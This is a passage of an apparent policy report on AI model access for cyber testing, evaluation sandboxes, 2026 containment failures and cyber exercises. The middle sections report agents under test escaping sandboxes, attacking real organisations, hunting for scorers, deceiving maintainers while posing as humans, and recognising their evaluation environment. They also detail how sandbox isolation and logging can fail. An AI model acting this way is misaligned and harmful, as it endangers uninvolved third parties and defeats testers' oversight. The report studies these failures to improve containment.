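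AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 at all, because only approved American partners had it. British officials could not check whether the model was better than Mythos 5 at attacking networks, how well its safeguards worked, or whether it attacked systems without being asked. AISI could presumably use Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models as an ordinary customer once they were on sale. But the normal safeguards would then have hidden much of what the models could do, and it would have been too late for AISI to help strengthen those safeguards before the launch.

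AISI continued some of its work. It published its results on Astra's unrequested attacks in late September. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI staff were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to models before release.

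By 1 December AISI had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's published list of models that had attempted the Zero Energy range included none from Anthropic. This doesn't show that Anthropic was still withholding its models, because the list may reflect the choice of models for one test. Access outside the United States had loosened by then, since an Indian company announced in November that it could use Mythos 5.2.

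Narayan said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has no major developer of its own and no law that gives AISI a right to access these models, so access could be interrupted again just as suddenly.

### Whose networks come first?

The American case is familiar, since states have long restricted exports of dangerous technology. American officials were worried about military and intelligence users in China and Russia. The official who spoke to Axios in June also wanted the model locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, which the official thought might take a few weeks. A government that knows its networks have weaknesses has good reason to want them fixed before more people get a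 tool that could find them.

Allies argue that they run the same software as the United States, so a flaw in a widely used browser or firewall is just as dangerous to them. A British hospital that can't look for the flaw remains exposed, even if the restriction was meant for China. Allied networks also connect to American ones, so an attacker who breaks into a British supplier may reach its American customers next.

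Patches reduce the harm a restriction does to allies, since a British hospital can install a Windows patch without having the model that found the flaw. But American partners have little reason to check software made by small British suppliers or the British government, so someone in Britain needs a model good enough to check it.

Nationality is also a crude way to sort users. The June order would have blocked a Canadian working on an American bank's security team but not an American criminal. It could slow a foreign intelligence service, but such a service can steal an account or hire someone with the right passport. Checking what an organisation does and monitoring how it uses the model would be slower, but would give far more defenders access at the same risk.

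A short period in which the US government examines a model first is easy to defend, but also excluding allied testers is harder to justify. There are few of them, they already handle sensitive information, and their findings help the developers. One warning from Britain's AISI was as useful to the US as to Britain. According to The Indian Express, AISI disclosed in August that an agent it was testing had invented online identities and posed as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website.

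Anthropic and the administration agree on more than the dispute suggests. The company says a government should be able to block an unsafe release if the law sets out a clear, fair process based on technical facts. Under such a process, allied testers could receive a model a fixed number of days after American officials do. That would keep the American head start and let the allies plan around it.

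### Europe's plan for being cut off

The European Commission published its action plan a week after the controls ended. It has not said what steps the Blueprint's contingency plan for lost access would include. Joint procurement would not help much while an export control is in force, because the developer could not legally supply the model.

A useful contingency plan would give the hospital another model to switch to. The action plan encourages organisations to use open-source models to find flaws and detect attacks. Nobody can remotely switch off a model that runs on the hospital's own computers. Such a model would be less capable than the restricted one, particularly in long attacks on whole networks. Some of the strongest open-weight models also come from China.

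Running a large model also takes a lot of computing power. The Commission wants to open its publicly funded AI computing centres to organisations that test or use models for cybersecurity, as part of what it calls "sovereign" computing, meaning computers that remain under European control. European companies hold about 15% of the European cloud market, down from roughly 29% in 2017, according to Commission figures cited by The Record. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%. A decision made abroad could still cut off access to a European model rented through one of those companies.

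The most ambitious part of the reply is the plan to build frontier models in Europe. The European Commission has awarded computing time to a consortium called EUROPA, which is to develop an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission is also funding a network of research laboratories and working with France and Germany to pursue new research ideas, attract talent and create companies. It is consulting on a public investment fund that would buy stakes in strategic technology companies and draw in private investors.

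The Commission thinks European frontier AI will need "hundreds of billions" of euros, but its plan cites the €200 million for AI and security mentioned earlier and €100 million for strategic defence technology companies. Even if the total were only €200 billion, those two sums would cover 0.15% of it, and neither is mainly for building frontier models. The Record points out that Meta alone was expected to invest around $125 billion in 2026.

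The Commission argues that not building these models could cost even more, and that the cost will grow as Europe falls further behind, but it gives no figure. The June controls lasted 18 days, and a fallback for cybersecurity alone would be far cheaper, so spending hundreds of billions has to be justified by the needs of the whole economy and defence. Europe could have open-weight models installed and tested on its own computers within months. Building its own frontier model would take years, and by then the American model it matched might already have been replaced.

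The EU's AI cybersecurity plan offers mostly recommendations, while Brussels relies on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The EU has some bargaining power because it has around 450 million consumers and the Commission can fine a developer or order a model off the European market. But threatening to ban a model is a poor way to gain access to it, especially when the developer wants to sell it and its own government has refused permission.

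### What international bodies can do

The Commission's AI Office will take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which AISI coordinates. The network began in November 2024 as a group of government AI safety institutes. In its joint tests, several institutes run similar tests on the same model and compare results. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A 2025 joint test of AI agents, which included cybersecurity tasks, was meant to improve testing methods rather than rank the models.

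This technical work is useful because shared methods would let one government rely on another's results when it cannot access the model. But the network cannot make a developer or a member government hand over a closed model, so it could not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Its members can still test open-weight models together.

The Commission also intends to work with NATO and the G7's groups on digital technology and cybersecurity, according to Mondaq. Neither NATO nor the G7 groups can overrule an American export control. The G7 groups bring together officials from large democracies, who can agree on common advice but then have to persuade their own governments to follow it. NATO has a more direct interest because its members defend one another and their armed forces share networks, and a restriction on foreign access can leave some members with weaker tools than others.

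In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, which serves a different purpose from an access agreement between allies. If an agent from one country starts breaking into hospitals in the other, officials need a quick way to find out whether it is an accident or an attack. They need named contacts who answer at night and can reach the developer, which an announcement alone does not provide. The channel also covers only two countries, so a British hospital in the same position would still depend on whoever the NCSC can reach in Washington or Beijing.

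## How are shared testing platforms built and kept contained?

A testing platform is a set of computers on which people run an AI model against imitation systems, record what it does and score the result. Governments want platforms that several organisations can share, since few hospitals, for example, could afford to copy their own network to test an AI agent. The platform must also keep the agent away from real networks. In the summer of 2026, several testing environments failed to do this, and models under test broke into organisations unconnected to the tests.

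### The parts of a platform

Suppose the hospital's security team wants to know whether an agent that starts on a receptionist's computer can reach the patient records. The test needs eight things:

| Part | In the hospital test | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated hosts and networks | Copies of the receptionist's computer, the records server and a scanner, with invented patients | The result says little about the real hospital |
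| Model connection | Sends the task to the model and brings back its replies | Nobody knows which version of the model answered |
| Tools | Let the model run commands and read files | The model can only describe an attack |
| Recording | Keeps every command and reply | Testers cannot tell a skilful attack from a forbidden shortcut |
| Scoring | Checks whether the model obtained a secret string from the records server | The model gets credit for claiming success |
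| Reset | Deletes the machines and builds new ones | The next run finds files left by the last one |
| Access control | Limits who can start tests and read the results | An outsider gets a list of the hospital's flaws |
| Isolation | Keeps the model's commands inside the simulation | The model attacks a real hospital |

### One run in Inspect

AISI published Inspect, its software for evaluating models, in May 2024. Anyone can use or change it. According to AISI, a test in Inspect has three main components: a dataset that holds the tasks and the correct answers, a solver that gets the model to work on the tasks, and a scorer that marks the result.

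For the hospital test, the tester describes the machines in a configuration file. Inspect usually creates them as containers, which behave like separate computers but share the core of one operating system. Inspect then copies a file with the secret string onto the imitation records server. Every task gets its own set of machines, so one run can't interfere with another's.

Inspect sends the task to the model, which normally runs on the developer's servers. The model replies with a command to run, such as one that lists the other machines on the network. Inspect runs the command on the receptionist's computer and returns the output to the model. These steps repeat until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit. The scorer then compares the answer with the secret string, and Inspect deletes the containers.

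The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, while Inspect runs outside it and sends them in. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a security feature, because an agent that takes over a container in the sandbox does not automatically control the program that runs the test. AISI acknowledges that an agent might in future attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and is working on defences.

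AISI grades isolation by the tools the model has, the barrier between the sandbox and its host computer, and what the sandbox can reach over a network. A quiz needs no tools. A test of exploit writing needs a strong barrier, because the model may try its exploits on it. For high-risk tests, AISI provides software for running virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer with its own operating system and are harder to break out of than containers.

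Testers can undo much of this protection by accident. If a tester supplies no network settings, Inspect blocks network access. A tester who writes a configuration file, perhaps to add the records server, replaces Inspect's settings. The container software then lets the containers connect to the internet unless the tester blocks it again, as AISI's *Sandboxing* explains. Blocking the containers' internet access also has no effect on tools that run outside them, such as web search.

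Resetting between tests can fail in a similar way. An agent that can write to a folder on the tester's computer could change the settings for later tests, so Inspect blocks sharing such folders unless the tester overrides it. A size limit can also spoil a result. By default, Inspect keeps only the last 10 MB of a command's output and gives no error, so a scorer that looks for the secret string near the start of a very long log would miss it.

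A large organisation needs more than Inspect. In its engineering playbook, AISI describes the computing power needed to host the largest open-weight models, and a layer between researchers and model providers that records requests and controls spending. METR built its own platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial. AISI helped CAISI adopt its sandbox software. Sharing software means these organisations don't each have to solve the same problems, but a serious flaw in it could affect all of them.

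### The platform that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to run

The European Union's platform is for operational testing of agents that scan for flaws, help repair them or respond to incidents. The European Commission expects it to serve finance, energy, health, transport and public administration.

ENISA, in coordination with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would decide whether the hospital could join the platform. The hospital would bring its own key to a model, the code that identifies it to the developer as a customer. It would also use its own tools, pay its own costs and be responsible for its methods. All participants would follow the same security and confidentiality rules. ENISA would then combine the results from different organisations.

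This arrangement means ENISA doesn't have to buy every model, but a hospital without access to a restricted model can't test it on the platform. Having to pay for the model and for staff to run the tests and read the records could also put off smaller participants.

Letting participants choose their own methods will make the combined results harder to interpret. If one hospital gave an agent far more tokens than another, the average of their success rates would mean very little. ENISA could reduce the problem by having every participant record the model version, tools and token limit. The plan does not yet require this.

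The organisers will first adapt and connect existing cyber ranges, and will build new ones only for sectors that have none. They could also upgrade a platform that the Joint Research Centre already manages. Companies can pledge their own ranges and may receive combined results in return. A power company's range could contain industrial equipment that would take years to reproduce. But companies choose what to pledge, and may well offer a network tidier than the one they use every day.

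ENISA will not use the platform to judge whether a model complies with the AI Act, because the European Commission treats operational testing and risk evaluation as separate jobs. An agent that patches the hospital's scanners perfectly could still help a criminal write ransomware. A regulator would also have trouble relying on tests in which each participant chose its own tools and methods.

The AI Office has a separate group for that work. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that France's national testing laboratory and the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone will develop evaluation tools and assess models on request.

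ENISA's director confirmed that the agency was also testing Chinese open-weight models on secure internal systems, according to Webtekno's Turkish report *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*. The report claims that the results will support enforcement of the AI Act, which fits poorly with the role the Commission's plan gives ENISA. Still, the tests suggest that ENISA already has some isolated computers.

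The shared platform is due by the end of December 2026. In August the European Commission described it as still to be established, and by 4 December neither ENISA nor the Joint Research Centre appeared to have announced its opening. The centre opened a campus in September where security organisations can try out new technology, according to its *JRC launches Security Research and Innovation Campus* (2026). It isn't clear whether the campus will have any part in the platform.

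### American and British testbeds

CAISI and AISI run testbeds for risk evaluation. They use some of the same sandbox software but differ in how much they show outsiders.

| | CAISI | AISI | ENISA and Joint Research Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Risk evaluation | Risk evaluation | Operational testing |
| Who provides the model | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | The participant |
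| Who chooses the method | CAISI and other agencies | AISI | The participant |
| What outsiders can see | Some assessments | Many results and much of the software | Probably guidance based on combined results |
| State in early December 2026 | Operating | Operating, after a partial pause | Apparently not open |

The American government keeps more of its tests secret, including the voluntary framework for covered models. CAISI, now called CAISSI, also works with Scale AI on tests that models have never seen. The first test contains 600 chemistry questions, but the same approach would suit a cyber benchmark.

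AISI has published Inspect, along with its sandbox software and more than 200 ready-made evaluations, so outsiders can check the software for mistakes and repeat many of the tests. A government can publish the software that runs a test and still keep the tasks secret.

### Common tasks and private results

To compare two agents fairly, testers must give them the same tasks, but sharing tasks widely makes them more likely to leak into training data. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that this is why governments need their own tests.

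A task kept off the internet can still end up in a model's training data. When a hospital tests a closed model with its own API key, the platform has to send the task to the developer's servers. Unless a contract forbids it, the developer could keep a copy and train its next model on it. Testers can change the passwords and network layout for each run so a memorised answer no longer works. They can also hide a unique string in each task and check whether later models can reproduce it.

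The results raise a different problem, because criminals as well as other hospitals would like to know which agent missed a flaw in a common type of scanner. ENISA plans to combine outcomes, but this does not protect participants when there are few of them. Suppose two hospitals test the same agent and ENISA reports an average of 40 false alarms. A hospital that had 30 can work out that the other had 50. With ten hospitals, it could calculate only the average of the other nine. ENISA should therefore set a minimum number of participants for each published figure, even if this means publishing nothing about an unusual machine.

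Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives a different reason for secrecy in the American case. Officials would want to keep the findings private because some capabilities the tests reveal could help in the government's own attacks. That is a good argument for hiding particular findings but a weak one for hiding who does the testing, how many runs they do and which safeguards they switch off.

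### How real should the network be?

AISI had long let models under cyber testing use the open internet, as human attackers do. Without internet access, a model may fail a test because it lacks a program that any criminal could quickly download.

Testers can provide tools more safely by installing them before the run or by sending all traffic through a gateway that allows only listed addresses. They must then guess what the model will need, and a wrong guess makes the model look weaker than it is. This hardly matters in an operational test, because the hospital would also restrict the agent's access in normal use. It matters more in a risk evaluation, but testers can add a missing tool and repeat the run, whereas they can't always undo an attack on a third party.

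An agent cut off from the internet can still learn about the organisation testing it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with an open-source agent in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An attacker could use such information, and a model could use it to recognise a test and behave differently.

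### The containment failures of 2026

| When | Model and test | Scale | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April, disclosed 30 July | Three Anthropic models in environments supplied by Irregular | 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | Unauthorised access to three organisations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents in an internal cyber test | About 700 of some 1,200 agents | Break-in at Hugging Face, with four accounts on other services also affected |
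| 25–28 July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Attempts to deceive real people, with no resulting harm found |
| Disclosed 4 August | GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment supplied by Irregular | One real website | The model exploited the site |

These failures had different causes, and the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating them as the same. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At Irregular, an environment was never isolated because it was set up incorrectly. AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, and none of the agents broke out of its sandbox.

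The attack on Hugging Face was the largest, and the company recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR reviewed the incident and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Keeping the scorer outside the sandbox, as Inspect does, protects it from tampering but doesn't stop an agent from searching for it elsewhere.

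The instructions for the tests at Irregular stated that the models had no internet access. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how Anthropic's three models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to treating the situation as a simulation. The newest model, an internal research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

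Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so the risk in any single run is low, but developers carry out enormous numbers of runs. The victims are also poorly placed to notice. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusion until the company told them. In one case, malicious code from the test also ran on computers outside the test.

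OpenAI's model attacked a real website because the site's address happened to match the name of an invented target. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports OpenAI's view that the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. Testers can prevent this mistake by using address endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve for such purposes. Cases at the contractor Irregular also involved models from Meta and Google. Irregular later traced the cases that its customers had made public to a single problem in one test scenario, which shows how one contractor's mistake can affect several developers.

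Detection was slowest in Australia, where an OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. During that time, the government could not check what the agent had seen, close the route it had used or warn anyone affected.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI published an unusually detailed account of its own failure. It was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code.

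Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and files for other agents working on the same challenge, and some later agents found and used them. AISI could give each run a fresh machine but could not reset the public internet. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. A new Mythos 5 run with nothing left behind by others might therefore have a less than 21% chance of taking such actions.

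Part of the cause was a mistake in the instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted task. But agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking outside systems, because it had not thought this necessary. It also admits that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models became more capable.

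The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they happened, and it noticed the behaviour only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI still does not know when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. It warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary use from a few events under such permissive conditions.

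### What testers and governments changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had completed the first phase of its security work, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. A new system monitors evaluations as they run and can block forbidden actions. AISI also said it would check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and it planned an independent review by METR.

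Irregular fixed the faulty scenario and notified those affected. It has since worked on documenting its set-ups, sharing evidence after an incident and rechecking its environments. The developers also paused some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

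SC Media's commentary proposes changing contracts so that an evaluator that discovers a mistake months later can tell each customer whether their tests used the faulty configuration. This requires the evaluator to record the version and settings behind every run. ENISA will need the same records if it connects ranges from many companies, since a fault in one could affect dozens of participants.

The most detailed American response came on 16 October, when CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists measures for each stage of an incident:

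- Before a test, the operator limits the agent to listed network addresses, uses machines once and then discards them where possible, and has people and AI systems attack the controls.
- During the test, monitors watch for actions outside the agreed limits. Decoys in places the agent should never reach raise an alarm if it touches them.
- If something goes wrong, the operator follows a shutdown policy that also covers a broken monitor, and preserves the evidence.
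- Before restarting, staff check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work.
- Afterwards, the operator reports incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and tells the public as early as is feasible where appropriate.

Some of these measures conflict. Discarding a machine after each run gives the next run a clean start but destroys evidence, so records need to be kept where the agent cannot reach them. The agencies' definition of a control incident covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. If a hidden instruction on a web page caused an agent under test to attack a hospital, the definition would exclude the attack, although the hospital would suffer the same damage as if the agent had acted without instruction.

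### Containment is still mostly voluntary

The ten American practices are voluntary for developers and evaluators, although any existing legal duty to report a cyber incident still applies. The companies' promise in the White House Accord to stop their models from breaking into computers in unintended ways is not legally enforceable either. AISI's new rules apply only to AISI. ENISA can make its security rules a condition of using the European platform, but a company that tests elsewhere would not have to follow them.

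The AI Act comes closest to a binding requirement to contain tests, because its duty to reduce systemic risks could cover the risk of an agent escaping from a test. But the act does not specify network limits or live monitoring, and the duty falls on model providers, while an independent contractor such as Irregular does not provide the models it tests. In Britain, the proposed amendment on AI incidents would help the government gather information after a failure, but it would not set rules for how to run a test.

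Detailed technical rules could go out of date quickly. AISI's decision to allow internet access, for example, was reasonable for weaker models but became dangerous within a few model generations. A blanket ban on internet access would make some risk evaluations less informative. A law could instead require testers to keep complete records, watch high-risk runs live and promptly notify any outside organisation that an agent reaches. The notification requirement is the best justified, because the organisation never agreed to take part in the test and may have no other way to find out that it was involved.

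## What do simulated cyber exercises show that model tests cannot?

Simulated exercises test how people respond to an incident, which model tests cannot do. For example, a test on a cyber range can show that an AI agent can get from a power company's office computers to the systems that control its substations, but not whether the night-shift engineer would recognise the intrusion or could reach a manager with the authority to disconnect those systems.

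### From the meeting room to the range

In a tabletop exercise, participants hear about an incident and discuss what they would do. This is cheap and suits ministers and executives, whose work in a real crisis would also be mostly discussion. But participants don't call the emergency number in the plan, so they won't discover that it belongs to someone who has left.

In a functional exercise, participants carry out their part of the response, such as sending warnings and filling in reports, but the attack exists only in the messages they receive. Cyber Storm, which CISA holds every two years, largely follows this format. Lawyers, press officers, IT managers and executives take part together, and the exercise never touches live systems, according to HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* (2026).

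A live-fire exercise adds real attacks on a range. The best-known is Locked Shields, run by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia. A red team attacks in real time while blue teams try to keep their systems running (EU Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026). The exercise shows whether the defenders can find and remove an intruder, but it takes far more work to prepare.

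Organisers can combine these types. For Cyber Fortress, an exercise in Virginia, CISA designed a tabletop to go with the work on a range, according to the Virginia National Guard.

### How to design one

Planners start with a measurable objective. A power company, for example, might want to know whether it can disconnect its substation controls within an hour of the first alarm without cutting off customers. The planners then write a scenario that forces this decision and break it into injects, which are timed events such as an alarm at 19:00 and a call from a journalist at 20:30.

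A control team delivers the scripted events (injects) and plays the roles of everyone not taking part, including police and suppliers. Observers record who decided what, when, and with what information. In the review, each problem should be given a correction, a person responsible for it, and a date for retesting it.

Simulated cyber exercises take many people to run. Cyber Shield, the US National Guard's annual exercise, needed 300 staff and more than a year of planning for just over 1,000 participants (Ramírez-Rodríguez, 2026, *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense*).

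Practical matters, such as who attends, also shape the scenario. NATO's Cyber Coalition lets each country adapt common storylines to its own infrastructure. In The Irish Times' *'There is real pressure'* (2026), an officer explains that Ireland chose to defend its energy sector because the electricity company ESB had sent a bigger team than ever before. It makes sense to use the experts who attend, but a sector that sends nobody may never get to practise.

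### CISA's two exercises of 2024

On 13 June 2024, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry, held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. CISA brought together more than 50 experts for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. The FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department took part, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. CyberScoop (2024) reported that cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

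The group worked through an incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not disclose the details at the time, which is standard for a tabletop exercise, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA later put the scenario on its website.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the organisers wanted to learn how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and what companies and agencies could usefully tell each other. CISA used the lessons to draft a playbook for working together on such incidents, then tested the draft in a second exercise with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their own systems. CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025.

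Testing a plan before publishing it lets participants find a missing contact or an unclear instruction before anyone depends on it. CISA's summary gives the objectives but not the mistakes participants made, so outsiders can't judge how much the second exercise improved the draft. CISA lists only these two exercises in the series. Both took place when an AI agent attacking strangers on its own was still a fairly remote possibility, about two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

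### AI in the exercises of 2025 and 2026

Other organisers have since given AI very different roles, and some of the largest exercises have left it out.

| Exercise | Type | Scale | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| French exercise at the AI Action Summit, February 2025 | Crisis management | Not stated | Attackers compromise an AI supplier and poison a model |
| RAND Europe exercises, published July 2026 | Tabletop | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Criminals use a frontier model for attacks |
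| Locked Shields, April 2026 | Live-fire | More than 4,000 people from 41 nations | AI in parts of the exercise, and defensive agents in a rehearsal |
| Cyber Europe, June 2026 | Mostly functional | More than 5,000 people | None described |
| US House war game, July 2026 | Tabletop | Members of two committees | An AI agent plays the attacker |
| Cyber Shield, July 2026 | Training and live defence | More than 1,000 people | Included, with few details |
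| Cyber Storm X, planned for autumn 2026 | Mostly functional | 2,000 people expected | "AI risks" among the threats |
| Cyber Coalition, ending December 2026 | Live defence on a range | About 1,800 people | None |

The French cybersecurity agency's scenario is the closest to the attacks on AI systems that worry standards writers. In ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), attackers break into an AI supplier and poison its training data, and the model's hidden behaviour later causes problems for customers, including a fictional airport. The exercise therefore tests whether the airport and its supplier can work out together that the model is at fault, which a test of the model alone would not cover.

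The American war game imagined a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. An agent built from public documents on American and Chinese cyber strategy simulated attacks on ports, freight railways and utilities, and members of Congress played the officials who had to respond, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The last scenario involved prompt injection. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider military crisis. Unlike a printed script, an agent can react to the players' choices. But nobody in a discussion has to make the attack work on a real computer, so an impossible attack might frighten the players.

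In Locked Shields 2026, 16 teams defended an invented country against about 8,000 attacks on systems that included power grids, satellites and an election system. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) mentions AI only in general terms. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a CCDCOE representative afterwards named language models as the most novel lesson, because they greatly strengthened both attackers and defenders. This is an organiser's impression, and comparing teams that did and didn't use the models would provide stronger evidence.

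Pihelgas (2026), who works with a research team testing defensive agents, describes an experiment from the March rehearsal in which several computers had the same vulnerability. Each computer's agent found the flaw separately and at a different time. If the first agent had warned the others, the team could have found the flaw everywhere much sooner. A test of one agent on one computer would have recorded a success and missed the delay. His account, on a software company's website, includes no measurements of how much the agents helped.

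CCDCOE also brought AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak into Crossed Swords, its training for offensive operations, according to Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*. One of Cyber Coalition's lead planners, however, told The Irish Times that the exercise doesn't currently use AI, partly because of security and ethical concerns. That same week, a NATO official warned that the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it could shrink to hours or even minutes. Keeping agents off a range shared by 34 countries is reasonable after the containment failures of 2026, and the control team could still imitate their speed by sending injects faster.

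An exercise without AI can also test arrangements needed to respond to an AI attack. Cyber Europe simulated attacks on ports and railways. The European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026) describes it as the first EU-wide test of the 2025 Cyber Blueprint, which sets out who does what in a crisis. (The planned Blueprint for structured access is a separate document.) Players also had to follow the procedure for calling in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026). If that procedure is too slow for a ransomware attack on a port, it will also be too slow for an attack by an AI agent.

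### When ministers face a misused model

The most informative published findings come from RAND Europe's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed with AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes senior officials playing Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

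In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials had spent the first turn working out how to pressure one developer, and much of that work was now useless.

Participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. They also had no baseline showing which infrastructure was most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis.

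Another conclusion is that governments need their own capacity to evaluate models. This is plausible, but the scenario gave the officials no reliable independent assessment, so they were always likely to feel the lack of one. AISI, which helped develop the exercises, also provides such assessments. The delay over the crisis threshold is more persuasive because the players failed to settle a question they could have settled themselves.

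### A Friday night at a power company

Suppose an electricity company in an EU country, near a border, holds an exercise in which an outside AI agent enters its network. The times below count from the first alarm, at 19:00 on a Friday.

| Time | What the players learn | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Someone is using an engineer's password and entering commands faster than a person can type | Whether to call anyone |
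| 0:40 | The intruder has left a file describing its job as a security test of a different company | Whether this is an attack or an accident, and whether that matters yet |
| 1:15 | It reaches a computer linked to the substation controls | Whether to cut the link, and who can order it |
| 2:00 | With the link cut, the control room can't operate 12 substations remotely | Whether to send crews, and how long to continue like this |
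| 3:30 | The file names the model the agent runs on | Whom to call at the developer, and what evidence to send |
| 6:00 | The developer finds two customer accounts that might be responsible | Whether to ask it to suspend both |
| 9:00 | The same file turns up at a grid operator across the border | Who should warn other companies, and how much to tell them |
| 22:00 | The national authority has still heard nothing from the company | Who sends the first report |
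| 30:00 | The developer says it has stopped the agent | Whether to reconnect the substations |

The agent takes 75 minutes to reach the link. Suppose the analyst spends 20 minutes checking the alarm, 25 minutes finding a manager who can approve the disconnection, and 40 minutes waiting while the manager asks the control room how it would affect customers. The order comes after 85 minutes, ten minutes too late. A model test can estimate how long the agent takes, and an exercise can measure how long the company takes to respond. The company needs both numbers to know whether it is safe, and it can probably save more time by deciding beforehand who may cut the link than by buying a faster alarm.

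If the link has been cut and a storm brings down a power line at 2:30, a crew will have to drive to a substation that the control room could normally operate in seconds. The security team may see the agent but not the weather forecast, while the control room may see the forecast but not the agent, so the exercise should put both teams under pressure at once.

The company could easily have trouble dealing with the developer because it isn't one of the developer's customers. An ordinary support form is too slow at 22:30. The developer needs exact times and network addresses to search its records, but the company's lawyers may not want to send logs that reveal how the network is built. Suspending both accounts would probably stop the agent but might also interrupt another customer's legitimate work. The control team can then change one fact and rerun the scenario. If the agent now uses an open-weight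 model on a rented server, no developer can switch it off, and the players have to find the company that rents out the server.

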